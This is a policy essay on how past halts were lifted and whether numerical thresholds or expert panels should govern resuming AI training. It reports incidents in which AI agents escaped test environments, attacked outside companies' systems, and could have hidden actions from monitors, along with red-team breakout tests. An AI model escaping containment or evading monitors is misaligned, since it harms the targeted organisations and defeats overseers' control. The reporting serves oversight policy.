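In these systems, numbers worked best where people agreed on the outcome to measure, such as a patient's death or a reactor core melting. The argument over aducanumab was about whether less plaque meant slower decline, which even a very precise measurement of plaque couldn't settle. In the FDA's terms, a sabotage score is a surrogate endpoint. The agency wants scientific evidence that connects a surrogate with the outcome that matters, and it separates validated surrogates from those that are only reasonably likely to predict a benefit. A sabotage score would be hard to put in even the weaker class, because nobody has shown that a lower score in one model means less danger from its successor.

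Both regulators also had decades of data on things that change little. A generator of a given type fails about as often from one year to the next, and the human body doesn't change between drug trials. AI developers can collect much more data in less time, since they can run thousands of trials in a day and have records of real misbehaviour. But they replace their models within months, and each new model may fail in new ways. A halt would give researchers years to study existing models, but not the future model they were worried about.

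Independent inspection is where AI is furthest behind for reasons that have little to do with science. The NRC stations its own inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, with a legal right to go where they need to. The FDA can inspect the clinics that ran a trial and reanalyse the results patient by patient. Outside testers of frontier models mostly work by invitation and on terms they negotiate with the developer, such as the confidentiality agreement under which METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Governments could change this by law or treaty without waiting for any discovery about how models work.

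## How past halts were lifted

Drug and nuclear regulators mostly decide whether something new may begin. Fewer authorities have had to decide when a halted activity may resume. Those that did had lists of conditions, scientific formulas or long risk studies to guide them, but none of these was enough to decide the matter.

### The space shuttle after Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had fallen off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing, letting hot gas enter it on the return. NASA, the US space agency, stopped flying its three remaining shuttles. In August the board that investigated the accident made 29 recommendations and said NASA should carry out 15 of them before the next flight.

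NASA asked a group of outside experts, led by the former astronauts Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, to check its progress. In the summer of 2005 they found that NASA had fully met 12 of the 15 recommendations. It hadn't stopped the tank from shedding foam, made the shuttle tough enough to withstand a strike, or developed a dependable way to repair damage in orbit. All three concerned the kind of accident that had destroyed Columbia. If the pass mark had been 80%, NASA would have passed despite these failures, since 12 out of 15 is exactly 80%.

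The group said that the shortfall didn't necessarily make the shuttle unsafe, though seven members separately criticised how NASA had managed the work. NASA made the final decision itself and launched Discovery on 26 July 2005. Cameras showed a large piece of foam coming off the tank. It missed the shuttle, but NASA grounded the fleet again the next day.

At a review in June 2006, NASA's chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, declared the next shuttle flight "no-go" because foam could still come off another part of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station until a rescue, so the danger was mainly to the vehicle. He also worried that more delay would squeeze the remaining flights into too little time before the fleet retired.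 O'Connor and Scolese still objected to the flight but didn't try to stop it, because they accepted that the crew could shelter on the station.

Discovery flew safely in July 2006, and NASA lost no more shuttles before the last flight in 2011. That record is only weak support for Griffin. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and if the risk per flight had stayed the same, it would still have had about a 68% chance of completing the 22 flights after Columbia without a loss.

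### The whaling moratorium

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, whose member states set catch limits together, voted to cut every commercial limit to zero from the 1985–86 season. The decision needed three-quarters of the votes cast and passed by 25 to 7. It called for the Commission to assess, by 1990 at the latest, how the ban had affected whale stocks and to consider setting other limits. Because the Commission only had to consider new limits, members could keep the ban whatever the scientists found.

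The Commission's scientists then developed a formula that sets safe catch limits using estimates of how many whales there are, the margin of error in those estimates, and the record of past catches. The limit is zero if a stock is below 54% of its estimated size before whaling. To choose between several candidates, the scientists simulated a century of whaling under each one, including cases where the whale counts were biased or the environment changed. They wanted a formula that would protect the whales even when some inputs were wrong. Nobody has tested a benchmark threshold for AI training nearly as thoroughly.

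The formula didn't end the moratorium. The chairman of the scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned in 1993 after the Commission declined to adopt it. In 1994 the Commission accepted the formula in principle, but members wanted to agree on inspectors and other controls before using it, and those talks deadlocked in 2006. Many members had also come to oppose all commercial whaling, even at catch levels estimated to be safe.

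Some states resumed commercial whaling despite the moratorium. Norway had formally objected to it, so it wasn't bound, and resumed in 1993. Japan hunted under research permits, including in an Antarctic programme that the International Court of Justice ruled against in 2014, then left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Both have set their catches using versions of the formula that the Commission had asked for, while the Commission has kept its own limits at zero.

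### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research. The pause covered experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or better at spreading through the air between mammals. The government also commissioned a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to study the risks and benefits, and the firm produced a report of about 1,000 pages.

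The study quantified many of the risks, but mostly in relative terms, such as how much more dangerous an altered virus would be than a natural strain. Absolute risks were harder to estimate because laboratories had poor records of how often people make mistakes. Relative risks help to rank experiments, but they can't show whether any of them is safe enough. An experiment ten times as dangerous as ordinary work might be acceptable if ordinary work causes a pandemic once in a billion years, but not if it causes one once in 1,000 years.

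The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a new review process. A group of officials would assess proposed experiments against eight qualitative criteria. For example, the research had to be scientifically sound, its potential benefits had to justify its risks, and there had to be no safer, equally effective way to answer the same question. The officials advised the funding agency, which made the final decision.

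That agency also decided which proposals to send for review, and in the first few years it sent only a handful. A panel with excellent criteria can still have little influence if somebody else chooses its cases. One advantage of a simple numerical trigger is that it leaves no such choice. Under the treaty's panel clause for AI training, every run above 10²⁴ FLOP goes to the specialists.

In May 2025 President Trump signed an order that again suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, at least until officials completed a new oversight policy. He gave them 120 days to write it. Officials could meet this condition for restarting without showing that any laboratory had become safer.

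### OpenAI's summer pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a controlled environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents also attacked four services that OpenAI didn't name.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then considered each type of work separately, resuming some under new controls while the rest waited for further changes. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, while it improved the isolation of its training systems and monitored more of what the models did.

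Separately, OpenAI said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold because the company said it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead. The run restarted ten days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says new safety and security requirements for the training environment were in place by then. It doesn't say how much evidence of alignment OpenAI had wanted, or whether that evidence led to the restart.

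According to the same post, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to reach forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI cites these results to support Astra's release, whereas the large run was meant to produce future versions of the model. The strength of Astra's 0% result as evidence also depends on the number of trials.

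OpenAI adopted one strict numerical rule, which covers when to stop work. If its monitors flag a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. The rule requires substantial computation, since OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much as the work it monitors, but it is easy to check afterwards whether staff followed it. OpenAI's published accounts of the August restarts contain no comparable rule for resuming work.

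Outsiders knew what OpenAI had changed, but Forlini found it hard to judge from outside whether the new controls would prevent another failure, since OpenAI hadn't yet published a full technical account of the attack.

### The September pause

In September, an agent in a supposedly offline training environment reached an outside chatbot through a configuration error, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start of the pause on 20 September, and NDTV's "2" may be a typo for "20".

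During the pause, OpenAI tested its defences by giving teams of its own AI agents a lot of computing power and telling them to try to break out. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited connection to the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down models.

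OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, gives the company's account of these changes. In a passage that The Tribune quotes, OpenAI says its testing found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. This fairly modest claim does not rule out routes that would take an agent some effort, or easy routes that the monitors would notice. Whether that is good enough depends on how quickly staff would respond and how much harm an agent could do first, which are questions for an expert panel more than for a benchmark.

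The list of flaws that the agents found is hard to interpret. A long list suggests that they searched thoroughly, but also that the system was in poor condition and might contain more. Software engineers sometimes estimate how many flaws remain by having two teams search separately. Suppose each team finds 20 flaws, and 16 of them are on both lists. The second team found 16 of the first team's 20, so it probably found about 80% of all the flaws. Since it found 20, the system probably contains about 25.

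| Flaws that both teams found | Different flaws found in total | Estimated number of flaws | Estimated number still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24 | 25 | 1 |
| 10 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| 4 | 36 | 100 | 64 |

A numerical clause could require the estimated number of hidden flaws to fall below a limit before training resumes. But the estimate assumes that the teams looking for flaws work independently. Two teams made up of copies of the same model would tend to find and miss the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low. A count also doesn't measure severity, and one serious hidden flaw could be worse than 64 minor ones.

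Outsiders had found weaknesses too. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. The weaknesses may have been fixed before training resumed on 1 October, but the public had only OpenAI's word for it, and the company's case for restarting relied partly on its monitors.

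The restart was also only partial. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access, and agents practise on stored copies of web pages instead. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the standard for restoring access is better safeguards that "justify broader internet access", and that OpenAI didn't say what those safeguards would be.

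Neither OpenAI's August and September posts nor these press accounts of the October restart give a numerical exit threshold. OpenAI may have used numbers internally, but outsiders couldn't check whether it had met them.

### Who could say no at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. NASA had a similar arrangement in 2006, when the safety chief could object to a launch and the administrator could approve it anyway. OpenAI moved away from this arrangement three days before the restart, with guidelines of 28 September that let several senior people veto a training run.

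By November OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to use by its own staff, and another before release. In each review, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for what the model can do and what it can reach. The company said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. That decision counts in favour of the process, since OpenAI presumably wanted to sell the model, but customers and rivals could only guess how far the model was from meeting the standards.

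### Anthropic's six weeks

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was postponing the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the decision didn't follow any incident. Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training, and wanted time to meet them. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, having already moved dozens, and said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

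The number of fixes shows that people were working, but it is a poor measure of how much risk is left. Neither Mathur nor Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* gives a score that Anthropic must reach by January, so outsiders can check only the date. The words "at least" allow Anthropic to wait longer if the work isn't finished, though it would then disappoint anyone who had planned around January.

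A delay of fixed length is easy to verify and hard to dispute. A company can also estimate roughly what it will lose by halting, which may make it more willing to stop. According to Mathur, leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so six weeks could be half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also waits 14 days before it lets a newly trained model help with research on future models. This wait would be useful if researchers discovered a serious problem on the tenth day, but if the problem took a month to appear, a rule based only on time would let the work go ahead before then.

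Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI developers need to slow down, but he calls stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He proposes a law that would let regulators block a company from training a model if they considered the risk unacceptable. The law would therefore apply a standard, although his own company's delay is tied to a date.

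### The power to restart

NASA restarted shuttle flights twice, the US government restarted virus research once, and OpenAI restarted training three times: after its two-week pause, on 28 August, and on 1 October. There is no public evidence that a measurement crossing an agreed threshold settled any of these six decisions. The cases aren't a random sample, since three come from one company and the others are well known partly because they were controversial. Even a random sample of six such cases would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to 39% of all restarts depending on a threshold. The cases also can't show that a numerical test would have done worse, because nobody tried one.

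In all six cases, the organisation that decided to restart also wanted the activity to continue. NASA wanted to fly, the health department funded the research, and OpenAI needed to train new models. The Whaling Commission, where many members opposed commercial hunting, kept its ban despite having a well-tested formula. This pattern suggests that organisations' interests may have influenced their decisions, but they didn't always do what suited them. NASA grounded its own fleet in 2005, and OpenAI stopped its own training.

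The shuttle case is a problem for supporters of fixed tests. The board had set the 15 conditions nearly two years before the launch, and NASA flew with three of them unmet because nothing required it to wait. A numerical threshold would have had the same weakness if the administrator could set it aside.

The whaling case suggests that drafters should also decide what happens when a test is passed. Under both the numerical clause and the panel clause, a state "may resume" training once it meets the condition, without a further vote. Under the whaling moratorium, members promised only to consider new limits, and changing the limits took another three-quarters majority. If the text had allowed hunting to resume wherever the scientists' formula permitted it, whaling of some stocks would probably have restarted under the Commission's rules in the 1990s. But states that wanted a permanent ban might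 then have refused to support the moratorium, and it would have failed if two of its 25 supporters had voted against it.

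## Whether numbers make agreements between states easier to reach

The whaling moratorium bound its members only because enough of them had accepted its wording. A treaty halting AI training would also need a test for resuming that rival states can all accept. One argument for a numerical test is that states would agree on it more easily. This argument draws on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling.

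In the 1950s Schelling asked people where they would go to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not agree on a place beforehand. He recalled in an interview with Steelman (*Thomas Schelling*, 2005) that many chose the information desk at Grand Central Station. The desk was no better than many other places, but each person expected the other to see it as the obvious choice. Schelling called an outcome that people converge on for this reason a focal point.

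Schelling (1980) argues in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that focal points also matter when people can talk. Negotiators often have a range of outcomes that both sides prefer to no deal, but no good reason to settle on one over another. A round number gives them a reason. A car dealer who calculates his lowest price as $2,507.63 is almost inviting the buyer to ask for $2,500. A negotiator who retreats from 60% to 50% can hold firm there, but if she retreats to 49%, the other side will expect her to keep going.

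Suppose one state wants the numerical clause to allow 1 failure in 5,000 trials and another wants 1 in 200. They could argue over any figure in between, but 1 in 1,000 is an obvious place to settle. A numerical limit also makes some breaches easy to see, because every party can recount the failures, but restarting training without an expert panel's approval would be just as easy to see.

The obvious number may favour one side. After many proposals for sharing the cost of a wartime relief agency, governments settled on 1% of each country's gross national product, the figure the United States wanted. Schelling thinks much of the skill in bargaining is framing the problem before formal talks begin. If one state's models fail once in 150 trials and another's once in 5,000, the first would want Annex A to report scores as percentages, because 99% would then be the obvious pass mark. The second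 would rather count failures per 1,000.

### Barrett and Dannenberg's catastrophe game

Agreeing on a target is easier than keeping to it. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) studied both steps in an experiment in which 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played a game in groups of ten for real money.

Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group, and could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten players, whoever had bought it. If the group bought too few chips, a catastrophe cost every player about €15. Each student also had a separate €20, which they couldn't spend on chips, so that nobody would end up in debt. The students first proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, both non-binding, and then all bought chips at the same time.

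Ten groups played each of four versions. In versions where the threshold or the loss was uncertain, a computerised spinning wheel determined it after the students had bought their chips.

| Chips needed to avoid catastrophe | Loss per player | Average target proposed | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
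| 100 to 200 | €15 | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

With a known threshold of 150, the obvious share was 15 chips each, and in the first version 56% of the students bought exactly that many. If the other nine players have bought 135 chips, the tenth can spend €6 on 15 chips and avoid losing €15. Buying one chip fewer would save €1 but trigger the catastrophe. Each player therefore does best by keeping the promise, as long as the others keep theirs. The two failures in the first version each happened because one player bought far fewer chips than promised.

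When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowered the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. A chip cost €1 and was worth €0.20 to its buyer, €0.15 from the lower risk plus the €0.05 payment, but it was worth €2 to the whole group. All ten players would have done best if everyone had bought 20 chips, but each could gain by leaving the expensive ones to others. In the third version, 82% of the students bought fewer chips than they had pledged. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no such difference, because a player who expects to lose €15 on average still has good reason to buy the last chip needed.

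In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg looked for the amount of uncertainty at which cooperation breaks down. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range w chips wide, an extra chip is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which exceeds its €1 price only if w is below about 16. The results fit this calculation. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) report in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* that 40% of groups avoided catastrophe when the threshold was between 145 and 155, but none did when it was between 140 and 160.

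Hurlstone and colleagues also ran a version with ten rounds, in which some groups learned halfway through that the threshold was within 10% of $120. Seven of those ten groups raised at least $120, compared with three of the ten that were not told. The difference could be due to chance because there were so few groups.

Nobody knows to within 10% how much training would make AI dangerous, as Scher and colleagues acknowledged when they chose 10²⁴ FLOP. States deciding on a halt are therefore in the same position as the groups that failed. Putting a round number in a treaty wouldn't change that by itself, since those groups also proposed targets. Earlier experiments cited by Hurlstone and colleagues are somewhat encouraging, because people cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

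States can make a threshold certain by attaching a penalty to it. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. An AI treaty could cut off advanced chips to any state that restarts training without passing the test. The state would then know exactly what it must not do, even though nobody knew where the real danger began. But the parties could also attach this penalty to ignoring an expert panel.

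Cooperating on AI may also be harder than cooperating in the game. The students' chips all counted towards one total, so a generous player could make up for a selfish one. If a single unsafe training run can cause a catastrophe, restraint by other states doesn't make up for that run.

### The 150-kiloton test limit

American and Soviet negotiators wrote the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits the size of underground nuclear weapons tests, in only about three weeks in 1974. Timerbaev (2007), a member of the Soviet delegation, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that the two delegations printed the finished text with a blank space for the limit. The Soviet weapons agencies had wanted a sliding scale, with one or two tests of more than a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on. The Soviet delegation saw that this would need very intrusive monitoring and left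 the decision to Nixon and Brezhnev, who settled on a single limit of 150 kilotons.

Accounts differ on how the limit came to be 150 kilotons. A former American official told Timerbaev that the US military had wanted 600 and that Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, pushed for less. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75, Nixon proposed 100, and the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Van der Vink and Paine think foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of these three limits, and that 150 was probably chosen because it interfered least with the American weapons programme.

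The two governments then spent years arguing about how to tell whether a test had exceeded the limit. Seismologists measure the magnitude M of the shaking and work back to the yield q, in kilotons, from

M = A + B log q + bias correction

where A and B come from past explosions of known size. The American formula relied on tests in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the signal. An equally large explosion in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested, produces a higher magnitude. The United States had seen the same effect in Alaska in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for a test of 80.

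The American values of A and B were secret, but if B was 0.75, analysts who left out a bias correction of 0.3 would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal test of 120 kilotons would then look like one of 300 kilotons.

In 1977 the Carter administration introduced a correction for this bias, and Soviet tests that had seemed to be around 300 kilotons now complied with the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* presents the change as a way to avoid confronting Moscow. In 1984 President Reagan reported that some Soviet tests were likely violations. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, replied that such accusations came from a failure to allow properly for geology. Van der Vink and Paine also found that the estimates were scattered about as widely as one would expect if no Soviet test had exceeded the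 limit. They add that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay one. (They were critics of those opponents, but the statistical point doesn't depend on their politics.)

The treaty required both sides to exchange data that would have helped settle the argument, but only once they ratified it. The US Senate delayed its approval partly because it doubted the measurements, so the data stayed secret until 1988. The two countries ratified the treaty in December 1990, after joint experiments to improve verification, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

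Both governments said throughout that they were keeping to 150 kilotons, so the number gave them a common limit for over a decade without ratification, but it didn't make breaches clear to everyone. A sabotage score would need a conversion too, from failures in a trial to danger in a more capable model, and there is no set of past catastrophes from which to estimate A and B. Annex A should at least require states to share their calibration data when they sign.

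### The 2 °C climate goal

In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, governments cited "the scientific view" that global warming should stay below 2 °C. Hurlstone and colleagues object that science has not established 2 °C as the point where danger begins. Scientists agree that dangerous thresholds exist but disagree about where they are. Research showed what more warming would probably do, but governments had to decide how much harm and risk to accept. Within a year, governments were discussing 1.5 °C, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 mentions both figures.

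Governments could agree on the 2 °C goal partly because it left each of them free to decide how much to cut its own emissions. As Barrett and Dannenberg note, the cuts that countries pledged after Copenhagen virtually guaranteed that they would miss the goal. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if it required a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 but let each state write its own trials.

### Iran's one-year breakout time

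Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked backwards from breakout time, which is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The United States estimated Iran's breakout time at two or three months and wanted at least a year, so that other governments could notice and respond. The deal therefore capped the number of centrifuges enriching uranium at 5,060 for ten years, and Iran's stockpile at 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to no more than 3.67% for 15 years.

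By a rough calculation, Iran would need about 12 months under these limits to enrich enough uranium for a first bomb. International inspectors set that amount at 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. Making it from the permitted stockpile and then natural uranium would take about 4,400 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. That is about a year's work for 5,060 centrifuges that each do 0.9 units a year. But if a skilled designer could manage with half as much uranium, Iran would need less than five months.

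The one-year figure thus depended on expert estimates of what a bomb requires and how well the centrifuges work, as well as a political judgment about how much warning governments need. Once negotiators had turned it into limits on enriched uranium and centrifuges, inspectors could measure compliance without repeating the argument. When Iran exceeded the 300 kg limit in July 2019, they confirmed it. But clear limits didn't hold either government to the agreement. The United States had already left in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits.

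A proposal from September 2026 would define an AI pause by breakout time, keeping permitted AI at least two to three years away from dangerous capabilities, such as fully autonomous self-improvement or the ability to carry out a biological attack. The allowed level could go down as well as up. If a more efficient training method leaked, for example, the parties might have to destroy their best models or give up some of their chips. The target is as long as three years because the actual breakout time might be only one.

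States can lengthen breakout time during a halt by removing chips, which gives it an advantage over a fixed limit on capability. In principle, it could therefore help decide when some training may resume. But it is hard to estimate for AI, which has no equivalent of the separative work unit that physicists use to calculate the work needed to enrich a kilogram of uranium. A better model also speeds up research on its successor. The proposal's author thinks full self-improvement is one or two years away, while the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected artificial general intelligence in 2050. These are different milestones, but governments would set very different limits depending on which forecast they trusted.

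### When vague words are easier to sign

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal explain why states often prefer weaker commitments. They compare agreements by how binding and precise they are, and by how much authority they give a third party to interpret them. Precise, binding terms make promises more credible, but they take longer to negotiate and leave a government less room to adjust if circumstances change. Looser terms let states with different interests or beliefs agree on something now and learn from experience.

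A standard of "acceptable risk" could attract signatures from governments that expect different outcomes. One might sign because it expects to restart training within a year, and another because it expects the halt to last for decades. A numerical threshold makes it harder for both to expect the outcome they want. If American models are known to fail 0.5 trials in 1,000 and Chinese models 4 in 1,000, both governments can see that only the American models would pass a limit of 1 in 1,000. The negotiators of the test ban got round a similar difficulty by finishing the rest of the text first.

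The panel clause lets nine specialists decide what its vague wording means, which makes it less attractive than the wording alone suggests. A government that wanted to interpret "acceptable risk" for itself might find this harder to accept than a numerical threshold. Vague wording is easiest to sign when each state judges its own compliance, but a test applied that way would hardly restrain anyone.

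Negotiators may also settle on a focal number that is wrong, such as 1 failure in 1,000 when safety requires 1 in a million. The limit would then be hard to change because nearby numbers are less conspicuous. If evidence supported a move to 1 in 1,300, somebody would ask why not 1 in 1,200, and the parties might keep the old limit until they could justify 1 in 10,000. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on a nuclear testing threshold below 150 kilotons, but they eventually stopped testing altogether, and zero is also a focal number.

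### Round numbers for capability but not for safety

Training computation already has focal numbers. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, traces 10²⁶ operations to a 2023 US executive order, issued before any model on the market had reached that level. California put the figure in its frontier AI law, New York amended its law to match California's wording, and Illinois followed. The European Union chose 10²⁵. Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for these definitions, and cites Epoch AI's projection that more than 200 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ by 2030. Lawmakers apparently followed precedent, which Schelling observed had far more influence in other negotiations than its logical importance justified.

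No safety measure seems to have a comparable figure. OpenAI's leaders would use perplexity to decide when developers must stop, but they give no number for the monitorability that would let developers continue. Part of the problem is that safety measures lack an independent unit. Kilotons, degrees and floating-point operations have a meaning outside any treaty, even if people dispute how to measure them in a particular case, whereas "one failure in 1,000 trials" means very little until the parties have agreed on the trials. Two states could therefore agree on the number quickly and still have nearly all of the negotiation left.

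### Government talks in late 2026

Heads of government have expressed their international AI proposals at or for the G20 in words rather than numbers. At the group's November 2025 summit, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact based on principles such as effective human oversight and safety by design, according to Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*.

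On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the leaders' summit is due on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails. The first is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others are that developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and that AI should benefit the public. The first guardrail resembles monitorability, but again has no figure attached. None of the four would halt training or specify when it could restart.

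The UK's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these may include more precise terms. But the institute will find a pass mark hard to justify. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a letter in which the institute says there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

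The United States may object to any guardrails, however Britain words them. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's warning with President Trump's position that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The United States might still sign an agreement based on general principles but not one with a numerical limit. Under general principles, however, each government could decide for itself whether its own developers were complying.

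## How international courts review scientific decisions

States that agree on a test can still disagree about whether someone has passed it. Suppose the panel's nine specialists vote seven to two that an American training run may go ahead, and China believes they are wrong. Or suppose they refuse, and the United States suspects they gave in to Chinese pressure. If the treaty lets states take such disputes to court, judges will have to review a scientific decision they aren't qualified to make.

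The standard of review is how closely judges examine a scientific decision. It ranges from deciding the whole question again, which lawyers call de novo review, to accepting whatever the specialists decided. No court has yet reviewed a decision to restart AI training, but two international bodies have reviewed comparable decisions. The World Trade Organization (WTO) hears disputes over health restrictions on food, animals and plants, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) has ruled on a Japanese whaling programme.

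### The WTO's rules on health measures

The SPS Agreement, part of the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, has been in force since 1995. It covers sanitary and phytosanitary measures, which protect people, animals and plants from contaminated food, pests and disease. Article 2.2 bars a state from keeping such a measure "without sufficient scientific evidence", and Article 5.1 requires the state to base the measure on an assessment of the risks, "as appropriate to the circumstances". If the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 lets a state act provisionally on the information it has, but the state must look for more and review the measure within a reasonable time.

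A WTO panel, usually three people, hears each dispute and may consult scientists. Either side could then appeal to the Appellate Body on points of law.

Under these rules, the cautious state must justify its restrictions, because WTO law favours trade unless there is a good reason to restrict it. A treaty halting AI training would instead require the state that wants to restart to produce the evidence. The WTO cases are therefore a better guide to how judges examine scientific reasoning than to who would win a dispute under such a treaty.

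### Hormones in beef and fire blight in apples

The European Union banned meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones, and the United States and Canada complained to the World Trade Organization. In *EC–Hormones* (1998), the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a risk assessment doesn't have to quantify the risk or show that it exceeds some minimum size. It also ruled that a government may rely on the views of a minority of scientists if they are qualified and respected.

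The EU still lost because its studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer in general, but didn't examine the residues left in meat. One scientist estimated that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from eating hormone-treated meat. The Appellate Body gave this estimate little weight because he hadn't based it on studies of the residues. Similarly, research showing that AI models sometimes deceive people would be a weak reason to refuse a particular training run if nobody had examined that run.

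*Japan–Apples* (2003) concerned fire blight, a bacterial disease that kills apple and pear trees. Japan accepted American apples only from disease-free orchards with a 500-metre buffer zone and three inspections a year. The WTO panel found no good evidence that ripe, healthy-looking apples had ever spread the disease. It called the restrictions clearly disproportionate to the risk, and the Appellate Body agreed that Japan had broken Article 2.2.

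Japan couldn't rely on Article 5.7's exception for insufficient scientific evidence either. The Appellate Body held that evidence is insufficient only if it doesn't allow an adequate assessment of the risk, and scientists had studied fire blight for decades. A state defending a halt to AI training would have a much stronger claim to this exception, because nobody has studied models more capable than today's.

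### What judges may ask of the science

The hormones dispute returned after the EU commissioned new studies and passed a revised ban in 2003. The United States and Canada kept their retaliatory tariffs on European goods, and the EU challenged the tariffs. The WTO panel consulted several scientists, compared their opinions with the EU's assessment and largely followed the majority.

In *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008), the WTO Appellate Body held that a panel should ask whether "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" support a government's risk assessment, making it objectively justifiable, and not whether the assessment is correct. The panel has to identify the science that the government relied on and check that it comes from a qualified source and meets the standards of its field. It must then check whether the government's conclusions follow from that science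 and whether they justify the measure.

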